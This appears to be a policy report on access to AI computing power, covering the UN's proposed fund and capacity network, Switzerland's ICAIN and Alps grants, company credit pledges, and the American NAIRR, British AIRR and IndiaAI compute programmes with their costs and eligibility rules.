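The Advisory Body's network has progressed further than its fund. In his 2025 report, Guterres invited governments to create national centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. Saudi Arabia and Kenya took up the idea during the General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), which covers a New Delhi session on the network. ICAIRE, a Saudi research centre on AI ethics, was one of the network's founders, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reports.

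The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building was formally launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026) lists institutions from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean. Less than two weeks later, Guterres said more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin (HIIG) was the first German research institute to join, as part of a pilot project. HIIG wanted to reduce the risk that entire regions only receive AI systems and rules made by others.

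The Advisory Body had wanted these centres to supply compute as well as teaching, with some of them hosting clusters. The founders instead emphasise cooperation, responsible innovation, and access to AI education and skills, according to Zawya's report on a meeting in Riyadh where Saudi Arabia and Kenya urged more countries to join. These aims are useful in themselves, and trained staff would make later donations of compute less likely to be wasted. But a network of teaching centres is a much smaller undertaking than a "distributed-CERN", and will become one only if members with computing clusters agree to share time on them.

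### The $3 billion appeal and the Geneva dialogue

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres appealed for $3 billion, the top of the range in his report. He called this "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), but that is true only of the very few companies with revenue above $300 billion. He argued that the businesses building AI would benefit too, and warned that without investment many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age.

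The next occasion was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly created this annual meeting and a scientific panel on AI in 2025. The United Nations scheduled the second session for New York in 2027. The dialogue has no budget for compute. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and asked for voluntary contributions to help delegates from developing countries travel there, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

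In his opening speech, Guterres named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026)). He later noted that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion on AI before. The meeting gave their governments a first chance to be heard, though it could not allocate any computing power. The Advisory Body had found a similar gap in 2024, when 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

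*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the fund among the initiatives that Guterres announced in Geneva. The fund had not been launched by 17 July, when Guterres promised at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to present recommendations for it soon and asked governments to support it (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026).

### The American objection

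The United States opposes giving the UN a larger role in governing AI. Its delegation in New Delhi had already rejected global governance of AI. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)). He was speaking at a meeting on the risks of frontier models, and his remark was not about the fund.

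The objection applies only partly to the fund. A voluntary fund can't regulate an American company or stop anyone from training a model. But the Advisory Body hoped shared projects would encourage countries with different rules to adopt common templates for governing data and models. It also suggested building safety tests into the infrastructure the fund pays for. Guterres's report links donated resources to "shared normative commitments". A government that opposes global rules on AI could reasonably suspect the money would help spread them.

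The United States cannot veto a voluntary trust fund, and other donors could start one without it. Replacing American companies would be much harder, since they are the obvious source of both cloud credits and the levy on transactions. China has been more supportive. It nominated a centre for the UN network, and one of its diplomats in Geneva called the network an important milestone, but China is also promoting its own international AI organisation.

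### The developing countries' case

Supporters of the fund argue that there is no commercial alternative. Expected returns in the poorest countries are too low to attract private investors until somebody else has paid for power, connections and training. Guterres added that the spending is an investment, not charity, because these countries would later become new markets. This argument supports a joint contribution by the whole industry better than a contribution by any one company, whose competitors might win the customers it had paid to develop.

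Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. Two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, went further in their *Joint statement* (2026), issued just before the Geneva dialogue. They called for an approach to AI led by the global South and based on human rights and environmental limits. A fund whose donors sit on the steering committee would meet that demand only if recipients had real power on that committee.

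Safety also gives richer countries a reason to contribute. The UN's scientific panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, and recommended that countries test systems in their own languages. Such tests need some compute and people who can run them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, pointed out that many countries can neither develop AI nor check models from abroad. Citing the World Bank, he said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

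### Bridgetown and the end of Guterres's term

The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers did not plan to negotiate an agreement but hoped for pledges. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and foundations give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit also issued a call to action for these groups and financial institutions to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

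A/79/966 leaves open whether each small state needs its own hardware. Under regional pools, states would share it. Fifteen Caribbean states sharing a 1,000-chip machine at 70% utilisation would each have about 409,000 GPU-hours per year, and together they would need to power only one building and pay one team. They would also have to agree on a host and on how to divide the hours. The proposal for regional pools, as Xinhua reports it, has no site, budget or link to the Global Fund.

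allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News report from the summit, still describes the fund as something that Guterres "has proposed". It mentions no donor, and neither it nor Xinhua refers to the recommendations he had promised in July. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so the search for a first contribution passes to the next Secretary-General. The General Assembly may decide whether the dialogue should continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, at the session that begins in September 2027.

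## Lent and donated computing time: ICAIN, company credits and grants

A few small schemes already match donated computing time with users, as the UN's proposed mechanism would. The main one is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which Switzerland launched in January 2024 to give researchers, especially in poorer countries, time on existing supercomputers. Its first projects began the same year, much sooner than a new data centre could have been built. But ICAIN has stayed small, and its users depend on the goodwill of the machines' owners.

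### ICAIN's founders and machines

Seven organisations founded ICAIN: the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), the technical universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), its Finnish counterpart CSC, the European AI research network ELLIS, and Data Science Africa, a non-profit that trains young African researchers. According to ETH Zurich (2024), the FDFA's state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, warned at the launch in Davos that companies might mainly develop AI that is quickly profitable and too expensive for people in low-income countries.

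CSCS provides time on its own supercomputers, at first Piz Daint and now Alps. Alps has over 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Time was also on offer on LUMI, one of EuroHPC's first supercomputers, which CSC hosts in Finland. Most African countries have no right to the EU's hours on LUMI, so any time for their researchers probably has to come from the share that belongs to Finland and its partners. Russo (2026), writing for CSCS about the pilot projects, mentions only the Swiss machines.

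Researchers apply with a project and should use only resources they can't get elsewhere. They have to publish their results and be open about their models and training data. ELLIS promised scientific advice on using the compute, according to Cyber Valley's *Top supercomputers strengthen UN SDGs and global sustainability*. In February 2024, the founders were already starting pilots but had not yet settled the selection criteria, according to FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024).

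Most of the pilots came from the founders or their contacts. The board chair of Data Science Africa leads one, and ETH Zurich and EPFL lead another with the Red Cross. This is a sensible start because engineers can give close support to a few partners they know, but good teams without such connections may find it harder to join.

### What the pilots did

The weather pilot has the clearest result. Ciira wa Maina, a professor at Dedan Kimathi University of Technology in Kenya and board chair of Data Science Africa, wants better forecasts for farmers, since 95% of farming in sub-Saharan Africa depends on rain. Maina's team ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, on Alps and compared its forecasts with measurements from more than 100 weather stations across Africa. Its rainfall and temperature errors were about twice as large as is typical for Europe.

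Maina attributes this to the training data. GraphCast was trained mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of global weather that misses some local African patterns. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) reports that ERA5 has biases in African rainfall because too few instruments cover the continent. It adds that global AI models use a grid of about 25 kilometres, which is too coarse to capture the storms that bring much of Africa's rain. Fine-tuning on regional data should help with the biases, but it probably won't overcome the limits of the coarse grid.

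The team therefore found a fault in the pilot that it has not yet fixed. Running a trained model like GraphCast takes a small fraction of the compute that a traditional physics-based forecast needs. Fine-tuning it takes more, and Maina hopes to do this next, so the team has yet to make its larger request for computing time.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted language models for humanitarian work, but its field notes and case files are too sensitive to risk losing control of them to a supplier. Blaise Robert, its adviser on AI, told Swissinfo (*How a Swiss-led global network fosters greater access to AI*) that it must not depend on "certain actors who could later bring negative operational consequences". ICAIN lets the ICRC keep complete control of its data, which may matter more to it than free computing time.

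Mary-Anne Hartley, who leads this work, described two systems at a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025). Meditron is a procedure for turning a general language model into a medical one, which the team can repeat whenever a better base model appears. Doctors test the result on an online platform, and their criticisms are used to revise the model. Legitron answers questions about international humanitarian law, including the law on war crimes. Hartley said that thousands of doctors were already adapting models to their own settings and that lawyers would test Legitron, but she gave no accuracy results for either system.

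A researcher at Busitema University in Uganda works on detecting plant diseases early with tools meant to run on smartphones. The remaining two pilots are educational and don't obviously need a supercomputer. One offers AI training to farming communities in East Africa, and the other is a game called "The AI Driving License".

### Budget and present status

Setting up a permanent organisation took longer than the founders had planned. CSC's *ICAIN* gives early 2025 as the target for full operation, but ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) called Katharina Frey, a Swiss diplomat, the "future" executive director. Frey held the post by February 2026. The founders also planned an independent legal entity in Switzerland to protect the network from political interference. The World Economic Forum's *Katharina Frey*, a short profile, lists her post under ETH Zurich, so ICAIN may still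 be part of the university.

Neither Russo nor the FDFA's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (July 2026) gives ICAIN's budget or the number of GPU-hours it has granted. The number of hours could be small. If each of the three research pilots had received 32,000 GPU-hours, the upper limit for a small grant on Alps, the total would be 96,000. That is about 0.16% of what 10,000 chips supply in a year at 70% utilisation, and it would cost $240,000 at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier.

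Staff probably cost more than the computing time. Maina's team had never used such a large machine and found the engineers at CSCS especially valuable. Hartley said in July 2025 that many people were working for ICAIN "out of good will" and called for common funding tied to measurable results. Without that funding, the network can't grow much, even if Alps has plenty of spare hours.

Hartley also compared ICAIN to a "CERN for AI", a phrase that the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, repeated in its report. The comparison fits ICAIN's aim of bringing scientists together around scarce equipment, but not its finances, because CERN's member states pay yearly contributions under a treaty.

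Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch Switzerland, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, welcomed an alternative to the big companies. But Müller told Swissinfo that ICAIN should also try to make AI more sustainable and just, instead of only finding more uses for it. The pilots mostly look for more uses, although the weather study showed where an existing model works poorly for Africans.

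### An open competition on the same machine

Besides ICAIN, foreigners can use Alps through the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme led by ETH Zurich and EPFL. Its access calls are open to researchers in Europe and beyond. The initiative planned to distribute 10–20 million GPU-hours in 2026, according to its *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* (2026). That is roughly a sixth to a third of what Alps can supply at 70% utilisation, and four to eight times Shikoh Gitau's estimate of Africa's yearly demand.

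Small grants go up to 32,000 GPU-hours, enough for about 110 fine-tuning jobs of the size used earlier. Researchers can apply at any time, and reviewers assess applications monthly. For large projects, researchers request more than 500,000 hours and compete twice a year. The third large call awarded 8.5 million hours, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*. That is nearly enough to train two models with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens each. The programme lists no call for requests between 32,000 and 500,000 hours.

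Swissnex's *Compute Grants & Collaboration Projects with the Swiss AI Initiative* explains that the programme is for researchers at universities and public research organisations who commit to open science. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* adds that charities, public administrations and start-ups may join a large project as partners but can't use the machine themselves. Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call* (2026) describes ICAIN as the programme's link to UN bodies and to researchers in poorly served regions. ICAIN can be useful to these researchers, who may need help forming a team and preparing a proposal before they can compete.

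### Other lenders

The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, a UNESCO institute that has long trained scientists from developing countries, has a similar scheme. It created the Consortium for Scientific Computing (ICOMP) to help these scientists get time on powerful computers. The consortium covers scientific computing in general, including AI.

UNESCO also works with CBPF, a Brazilian physics centre that lets young researchers use its AI machines remotely. The offer includes training and mentoring as well as computing time, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *UNESCO Opens Call for Remote Access to AI Infrastructure*. The lender is a middle-income country, and some of the eligible users are from neighbouring countries.

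AISCA (AI Skills and Compute Africa) plans compute grants for African researchers and innovators. It had 306 applications from 22 countries on a waiting list before it opened its formal call. The list is good evidence of interest, but applicants joined it by filling in a three-minute form, so it is weak evidence of how many could use a GPU straight away.

| Scheme | Who supplies the machines | Who can use them | Stated amount |
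|---|---|---|---|
| ICAIN | CSCS in Switzerland, CSC in Finland | Selected public-interest projects | None |
| Swiss AI Initiative | CSCS | Academic and public researchers in Europe and beyond | 10–20 million GPU-hours in 2026 |
| UNESCO and CBPF | CBPF in Brazil | Students and junior researchers from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Ukraine and small island states | None |
| AISCA | Not named on the waiting list | African innovators and researchers, first in Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Rwanda | None |

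### Donated compute to run open models

Most of these schemes help people develop or study models, but the Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, helps people use them. It combines donated compute from several countries and offers the public free access to open models, including Apertus, a Swiss language model trained on Alps. The utility is the main host for Apertus, according to *Position*, by Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026). Several of them belong to the Public AI Network, which promotes publicly supported AI, so they are not neutral.

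They argue for the utility on the grounds that an open model is useless to most people until somebody pays to run it. Keeping one copy of the earlier 70-billion-parameter model available would cost about $44,000 a year at $2.50 an hour. If a donor withdraws and no other can take over, users lose the service, which is a good reason to have donors in several countries.

Apertus also gained a commercial host in September 2026, when the Swiss company Proton added version 1.5 to its AI assistant, Lumo. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gave the model's developers their first direct feedback from real-world use. So a free public service had kept Apertus available without giving its developers the information they needed to improve it. Tan and colleagues themselves warn that such information often stays with whoever hosts a model.

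Sharing a finished model can also cost less than lending computing time. AI Singapore, the national AI programme, works with the Swiss team to build on the team's open models for Southeast Asian languages, though it still needs compute for its own fine-tuning.

### Company credits

Companies have made larger promises than the supercomputing centres. In September 2024 the US State Department announced the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The partners pledged more than $100 million for developing countries. The pledge combined compute credits with training and local datasets, so it doesn't translate into an amount of compute, and recipient countries have no figure to check delivery against. If $100 million were spent entirely on renting GPUs at $2.50 an hour, it would buy 40 million GPU-hours.

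AI companies also give credits to outside researchers who test their models. Tan and colleagues mention grants of $1,000 or more, which the code of practice under the EU's AI Act encourages. These credits pay for queries to a model on the company's own servers, but they don't let the researcher inspect or retrain it. The company may monitor what the researcher does and can end the access, and the researcher often can't verify that the model is the version the public uses.

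A credit on a general cloud service is more useful for independent work, because the recipient can rent chips and install any open model. A model's terms of use can also limit that work. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, which could prevent a university from using that output to train a model in its own language.

### Compute for safety research

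Safety researchers are a natural group to support, since their results are useful to every country and universities often can't afford their experiments. The largest international effort is the Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute for research into making advanced AI systems behave as people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. Each successful team can get up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud division promised up to £5 million in compute credits. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new contributors, and had chosen its first 60 projects in eight countries.

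At $2.50 per GPU-hour and $1.35 to the pound, £5 million buys about 2.7 million GPU-hours, or 45,000 for each of the 60 projects if they shared it equally. With that, a team could run about 155 of the earlier fine-tuning jobs, plenty for many experiments on open models. Receiving money as well as credits also helps because a researcher can hire somebody to run the experiments.

Some donors develop the systems this research may criticise. A government institute leads the selection, so a company can't simply reject an awkward proposal, though it could decline to contribute again.

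A shared service like EGI's can reduce the compute each team needs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, hosts open models and lets researchers examine and alter their internal calculations over the internet. This suits interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its output, but it works only for models whose parameters are public.

### Quick to start, easy to stop

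Lent computing time works best when a project produces something lasting. LAION, a non-profit that produces open datasets and models, trained its openCLIP models, which connect images with text, on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy, so it didn't need its own machine. The models remained available after the computing time ran out. Users have downloaded them more than 60 million times, according to Tan and colleagues, one of whom works for both LAION and the German centre.

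A service for farmers or hospitals needs compute for as long as people use it, but a large grant on Alps lasts one year. Maina's team has to find more computing time before it can correct the forecasts, and a weather service based on its work would need a reliable machine every day. Companies can withdraw free access even sooner. Alibaba ended free access to its coding assistant, Qwen Code, in April 2026.

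Dividing compute into many grants also has a drawback. European teams used public supercomputers to train separate models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian. Tan and colleagues argue that this left no team with enough hours to build a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, recently received more than 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines. It has so far released mostly small reference models, so it is too early to tell whether concentrating the hours works better. Small grants still suit researchers who want to adapt an existing model to one language.

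Donors could make renewal more predictable without building anything new. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that funders of public-interest AI base renewal on regular reports of results. A host such as CSCS could promise a second year to any project that met agreed targets, and give several months' notice before ending support. Users would still not own the machine, but the notice would give them time to find another.

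## National programmes in the United States, Britain and India

Schemes that lend computing time across borders have little of it. National programmes have much more, and designers of international schemes often use three of them as models. The United States pools machines and credits that agencies and companies already own. Britain buys its own supercomputers, and India pays part of the cost when approved users rent chips from private cloud companies.

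### The American pool

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the university research in the United States, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 without building a new machine for it. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes the pilot as a federation of federal supercomputers, cloud credits from companies, datasets and trained models, and says a small NSF team kept it running with "a lot of goodwill from resource providers". Participating companies included Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026).

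Researchers apply in a monthly cycle to use one of these resources rather than to receive money. A team training its own model might get hours on a government supercomputer, and a team studying commercial chatbots might get credits from their developer. This resembles the matching mechanism that Guterres proposed for donated compute, except that it works within one country, where a single agency knows both the donors and the applicants.

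The pilot grew quickly. In autumn 2025 it had the support of 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners and had served more than 400 research teams, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later, Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* that it had served about 900 teams and educators in all 50 states. NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

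These figures don't include the amount of compute. Neither NSF nor Bruch gives a total in GPU-hours, and calculating one would mean adding supercomputer time to credits for querying a company's model, which have no common unit. The average project could have received a few hundred GPU-hours or a hundred thousand. A government that wants to copy NAIRR can therefore learn that many researchers will apply to such a pool, but not whether the pool gives them enough compute for serious training runs.

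NSF had planned to end the pilot in January 2026. On 1 September it instead announced a permanent NAIRR Operations Center and gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The two centres will coordinate the providers, run a single national portal, train users and help them when their software fails. They will also set up a forum where users can say what they need. NSF wants them to work with the regional hubs it funds separately, where universities, state governments, companies and charities try to widen local access.

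The $35 million award pays for operations and coordination but not for infrastructure such as chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. It provides $7 million a year for staff and software, the kind of steady funding that ICAIN lacks. Agencies and companies still decide what computing resources to contribute, so the supply could shrink when chips are scarce and researchers need it most.

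### Britain's own machines

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, the same type used in the Swiss supercomputer Alps. At 70% utilisation, it supplies about 33.4 million H100-class GPU-hours a year. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. The government has committed more than £350 million to the two machines by 2030, according to the OECD.

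Because the state paid for the machines, officials can decide in advance how many hours to set aside for each kind of user. They have done this through separate access routes, set out in Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* and in guidance from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder:

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | UK-based researchers in universities, companies and elsewhere | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
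| Rapid Access | UK-registered small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed in January 2026) | Research organisations and companies | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months |
| AI Open Access | Projects in priority areas such as medicine, materials and fusion | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

A team can start with a small request and apply for more later. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* recommends the Gateway route to people who have never used an AI supercomputer and to those who want to measure how well their code runs before asking for more. This is a better progression than the one on Alps, where no call covers medium-sized requests. A UKRI call for AI in science left a similar gap because it accepted no request under 200,000 hours.

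The AI Open Access route offers up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a quarter of what Isambard-AI supplies in a year. Its largest award, 1.4 million hours, would cover about a third of the 70-billion-parameter training run in the earlier example. So the AIRR can support substantial research on models but leaves training the largest ones to companies. Quotas spread each project's hours over its lifetime, which keeps projects from all using their hours in the last month but also makes it harder for a team to finish one big run quickly.

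In its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the government aimed to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI alone would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the minimum for a finished large-scale EU gigafactory. The AIRR shows signs of growth, but not yet on that scale. UKRI now offers Gateway users a newer machine, Zenith, alongside Isambard-AI. In July 2026 the government also added a call for cloud access, according to the change log of its *AI Research Resource* (2026) page. This suggests that it will supplement its own machines with commercial capacity.

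### How India enlists private suppliers

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, about $1.1 billion at ₹97 to the dollar. Compute is one of its seven parts. The government owns hardly any of the chips in the mission's shared pool. It invites cloud companies to bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid becomes the rate for that type. Companies that accept the rate join a panel of approved suppliers. They buy, house and run the chips, and users rent from them through a government portal.

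This filled the pool quickly. By March 2025 bidders had offered 14,517 GPUs against a target of 10,000, according to a government reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament. More than 12,000 of the GPUs in the first round were H100s. A year after that reply, the pool had 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS (2026). The government announced another 20,000 in February 2026, but the bidding round officials described in October was for 10,000. In Convergence Now's *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*, Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission estimated that the country had about 62,000 GPUs in total and would need 100,000 to 200,000 in the future.

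Counts like these overstate how much is ready to use. Suppliers can join the panel before they have installed everything they offered, and two of them, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, have had installation delays, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). The government has also ordered its own system, rated at about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, for a data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to sixteen-bit arithmetic, the system is equivalent to only about 1,100 H100s.

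Two separate discounts make the pool cheap. The first comes from the bidding. In a tender table from January 2025, published by the government's press office, PIB, the lowest bid for an H100 was ₹139 an hour, against a market price of ₹400.50. The second is a subsidy of up to 40%, which the government pays towards an approved project, leaving the user to pay the supplier the rest. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* listed eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 each. After the subsidy, that comes to:

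₹153 × 0.6 = ₹92 per GPU-hour

Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) gives the same figure for the subsidised H100. Ministers more often quote ₹65, an average across every type of chip in the pool. Slower chips such as Nvidia's L4 and Intel's Gaudi 2 lower the average, and nobody can rent an H100 at that rate.

The price list also has oddities that applicants should look out for. Eight H200s cost ₹1,125 an hour, less than eight H100s, although the H200 is newer and has more memory. Eight of the much older A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory cost ₹3,176 an hour, nearly three times as much as the H200s. The lowest bid for a chip is a low price only if several companies want to supply it, and there was probably little competition for some types.

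### Who gets time in India, and how much they use

Applicants must first prove they are eligible. A researcher can qualify with 150 citations, a paper in a sufficiently prominent journal, or an h-index of 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each. Those who pass submit a project proposal and a draft bill. The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours, and a committee reviews larger ones, according to IndiaAI.

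By March 2026 the Indian government had approved 190 projects: 78 from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and small companies, and 36 from academics and students. Approvals rose to 237 by August, totalling 9.3 million GPU-hours, or about 39,000 per project, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The total is 4% of what 38,231 chips would supply in a year at 70% utilisation. Britain's AI Open Access call offers almost as many hours from a machine with a seventh as many chips.

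The 9.3 million hours probably leave out most of the work on large Indian models. Sarvam AI, a start-up the government chose to build one, was to get 4,096 H100s for six months, according to press reports summarised on the website veda.ng. Running around the clock, they would supply nearly 18 million GPU-hours, about twice the total for all 237 projects. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists ₹13.3 billion in allocated subsidies in total, enough to pay the full price of about 87 million hours on an H100.

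Reports disagree on how much of these model builders' compute bills the government pays. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups Building Foundational AI* quoted a person familiar with the scheme as saying that it pays the whole bill. Sarvam's reported subsidy was ₹987 million of a ₹2.47 billion bill, the usual 40%. The government was to receive debt convertible into a 1–2% stake in the company. Taxpayers would then share in any success, which none of the American or British routes provides for. The results so far include two Sarvam models with 30 and 105 billion parameters. The Mission had selected 20 model proposals by August 2026, and the applicants keep the intellectual property.

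Use is low. Veda.ng relays figures from The Economic Times, which saw a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs. IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of these to projects, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of the total. Suppliers may have rented some of the rest to ordinary customers. But a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

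There are two plausible explanations, and they call for different remedies. One is that the rules keep people out. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that the subsidy replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one, because officials have to ration subsidised hours by checking every applicant. Founders have complained about eligibility, uncertainty over renewal, and a seven-day limit on some fine-tuning leases, which allows only 1,344 GPU-hours on eight chips. Simpler rules would help with all of these problems.

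The other explanation is that India does not yet have enough teams that need tens of thousands of chips. Start-up executives and cloud experts told Business Standard (2026) that cheap compute alone is unlikely to close the country's gap in AI. The small number of academic projects fits either explanation. Takshashila's criticism is convincing for small users, who have the least time for paperwork, but simpler forms would do little to fill 25,000 GPUs. Martin Tisné and Shikoh Gitau raised the same risk about data centres in poorer countries, and India has run into it despite its large software industry.

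The government's response has been to protect the suppliers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that in the new round for 10,000 GPUs it will buy five years of GPU time from the winners in advance, then hand it out as people apply. If it bought every hour, the bill would depend heavily on the chip:

10,000 × 8,760 × 5 × ₹57 = ₹25 billion for Intel's Gaudi 2

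10,000 × 8,760 × 5 × ₹168 = ₹74 billion for AMD's MI300X

The second sum is 71% of the Mission's budget. IndiaAI had received only ₹4 billion of that budget by February 2026, so keeping the promise would greatly increase actual spending. The promise also moves the risk of unused machines from the companies to the taxpayer. The EU's gigafactory tender uses the same kind of five-year purchase, but the EU and its member states are buying a modest share of each site.

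### What 10,000 GPU-hours cost a university

Suppose a university team needs 10,000 GPU-hours on H100-class chips, enough for about 34 fine-tuning jobs of the size used earlier. AI Tech Connect puts the Indian pool's rates at roughly ₹115–150 per GPU-hour, about 42% below the market price. That implies a market price of about ₹200–260, or $2.00–2.70, which is the H100 price used in the table.

| Where the hours come from | What the team pays | What the provider or government pays |
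|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Nothing | Depends on the machine or credits |
| AIRR, Gateway route | Nothing | About £18,000 ($24,000) |
| IndiaAI pool | ₹918,000 ($9,500) | ₹612,000 ($6,300) |
| Open market | About $20,000–27,000 | Nothing |

The British figure is a rough estimate, made by spreading the £350 million over five years of use of Isambard-AI and Dawn at 70% utilisation. This gives £1.76 per GPU-hour, or about $2.40 at $1.35 to the pound. The cost of a comparable hour is somewhat higher, because Dawn's chips are slower than Isambard-AI's. On this estimate, owning the machines costs Britain about as much as renting the same number of hours. The benefit of owning them is control over who uses them and protection against a sudden rise in prices.

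India's full price of $1.58 an hour is below the open-market rate even before any subsidy, and with the subsidy a university pays less than half the market rate. India's is still the only one of the three programmes that charges academics, so a laboratory with no grant can use Isambard-AI but not an H100 in Mumbai. This may be part of the reason so few of the Indian programme's projects are academic.

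The programmes also differ in how long a team waits and how freely it can work. A request for 10,000 hours exceeds India's limit for automatic approval, so it goes to the committee, which takes applications up to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. A team that applies on 1 March hears on 10 April and then has 30 days to start. A British team must use its Gateway hours within three months, which means running between four and five chips day and night. The award includes no money for staff, so a professor without a student free to do the work gains little from it. A team that pays the market price can start the same day and stop at any time.

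NAIRR is the hardest to compare, because a GPU-hour may be on an old chip or a new one, and some awards are credits for querying a model rather than GPU-hours. Credits may be more useful to a team that only wants to compare existing chatbots.

### Whether foreigners can use them

All three programmes serve people who work in the country that runs them. NSF's call for the operations centre, reproduced in NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, describes connecting "U.S. researchers and educators" with computing resources. To use NAIRR, a scientist in Nairobi would probably have to join a project led from an American university. The American government has backed offers of compute to other countries through separate channels, such as the State Department's 2024 partnership with technology companies, rather than by opening NAIRR to them.

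Britain's rules are more explicit. Gateway applicants must be based in the UK, companies that use Rapid Access must be registered there, and the work must take place in Britain. Eligibility depends on location rather than nationality, so foreign researchers in Britain are better placed than British researchers abroad. Britain's membership of EuroHPC lets its researchers apply to use European machines without opening the AIRR to Europeans in return. Britain also has a compute agreement with Canada, which is better discussed with the proposals for a joint centre.

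IndiaAI's eligibility criteria include no nationality requirement, but start-ups need official recognition, which requires a firm or partnership incorporated in India. A foreign-owned company with an Indian subsidiary might therefore qualify. Researchers abroad have no obvious way to get access, and the New Delhi declaration, which India drafted as host of the summit, committed none of the pool to other countries.

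Foreigners may soon be able to rent the same chips at full price. The government has agreed to suppliers' request to sell to customers anywhere in the world until Indian demand picks up. Officials told Business Standard that suppliers will have to charge these customers more than the pool's rates, which are for subsidised users. Because these are ordinary commercial sales, they help a company in Singapore more than a university in Malawi.

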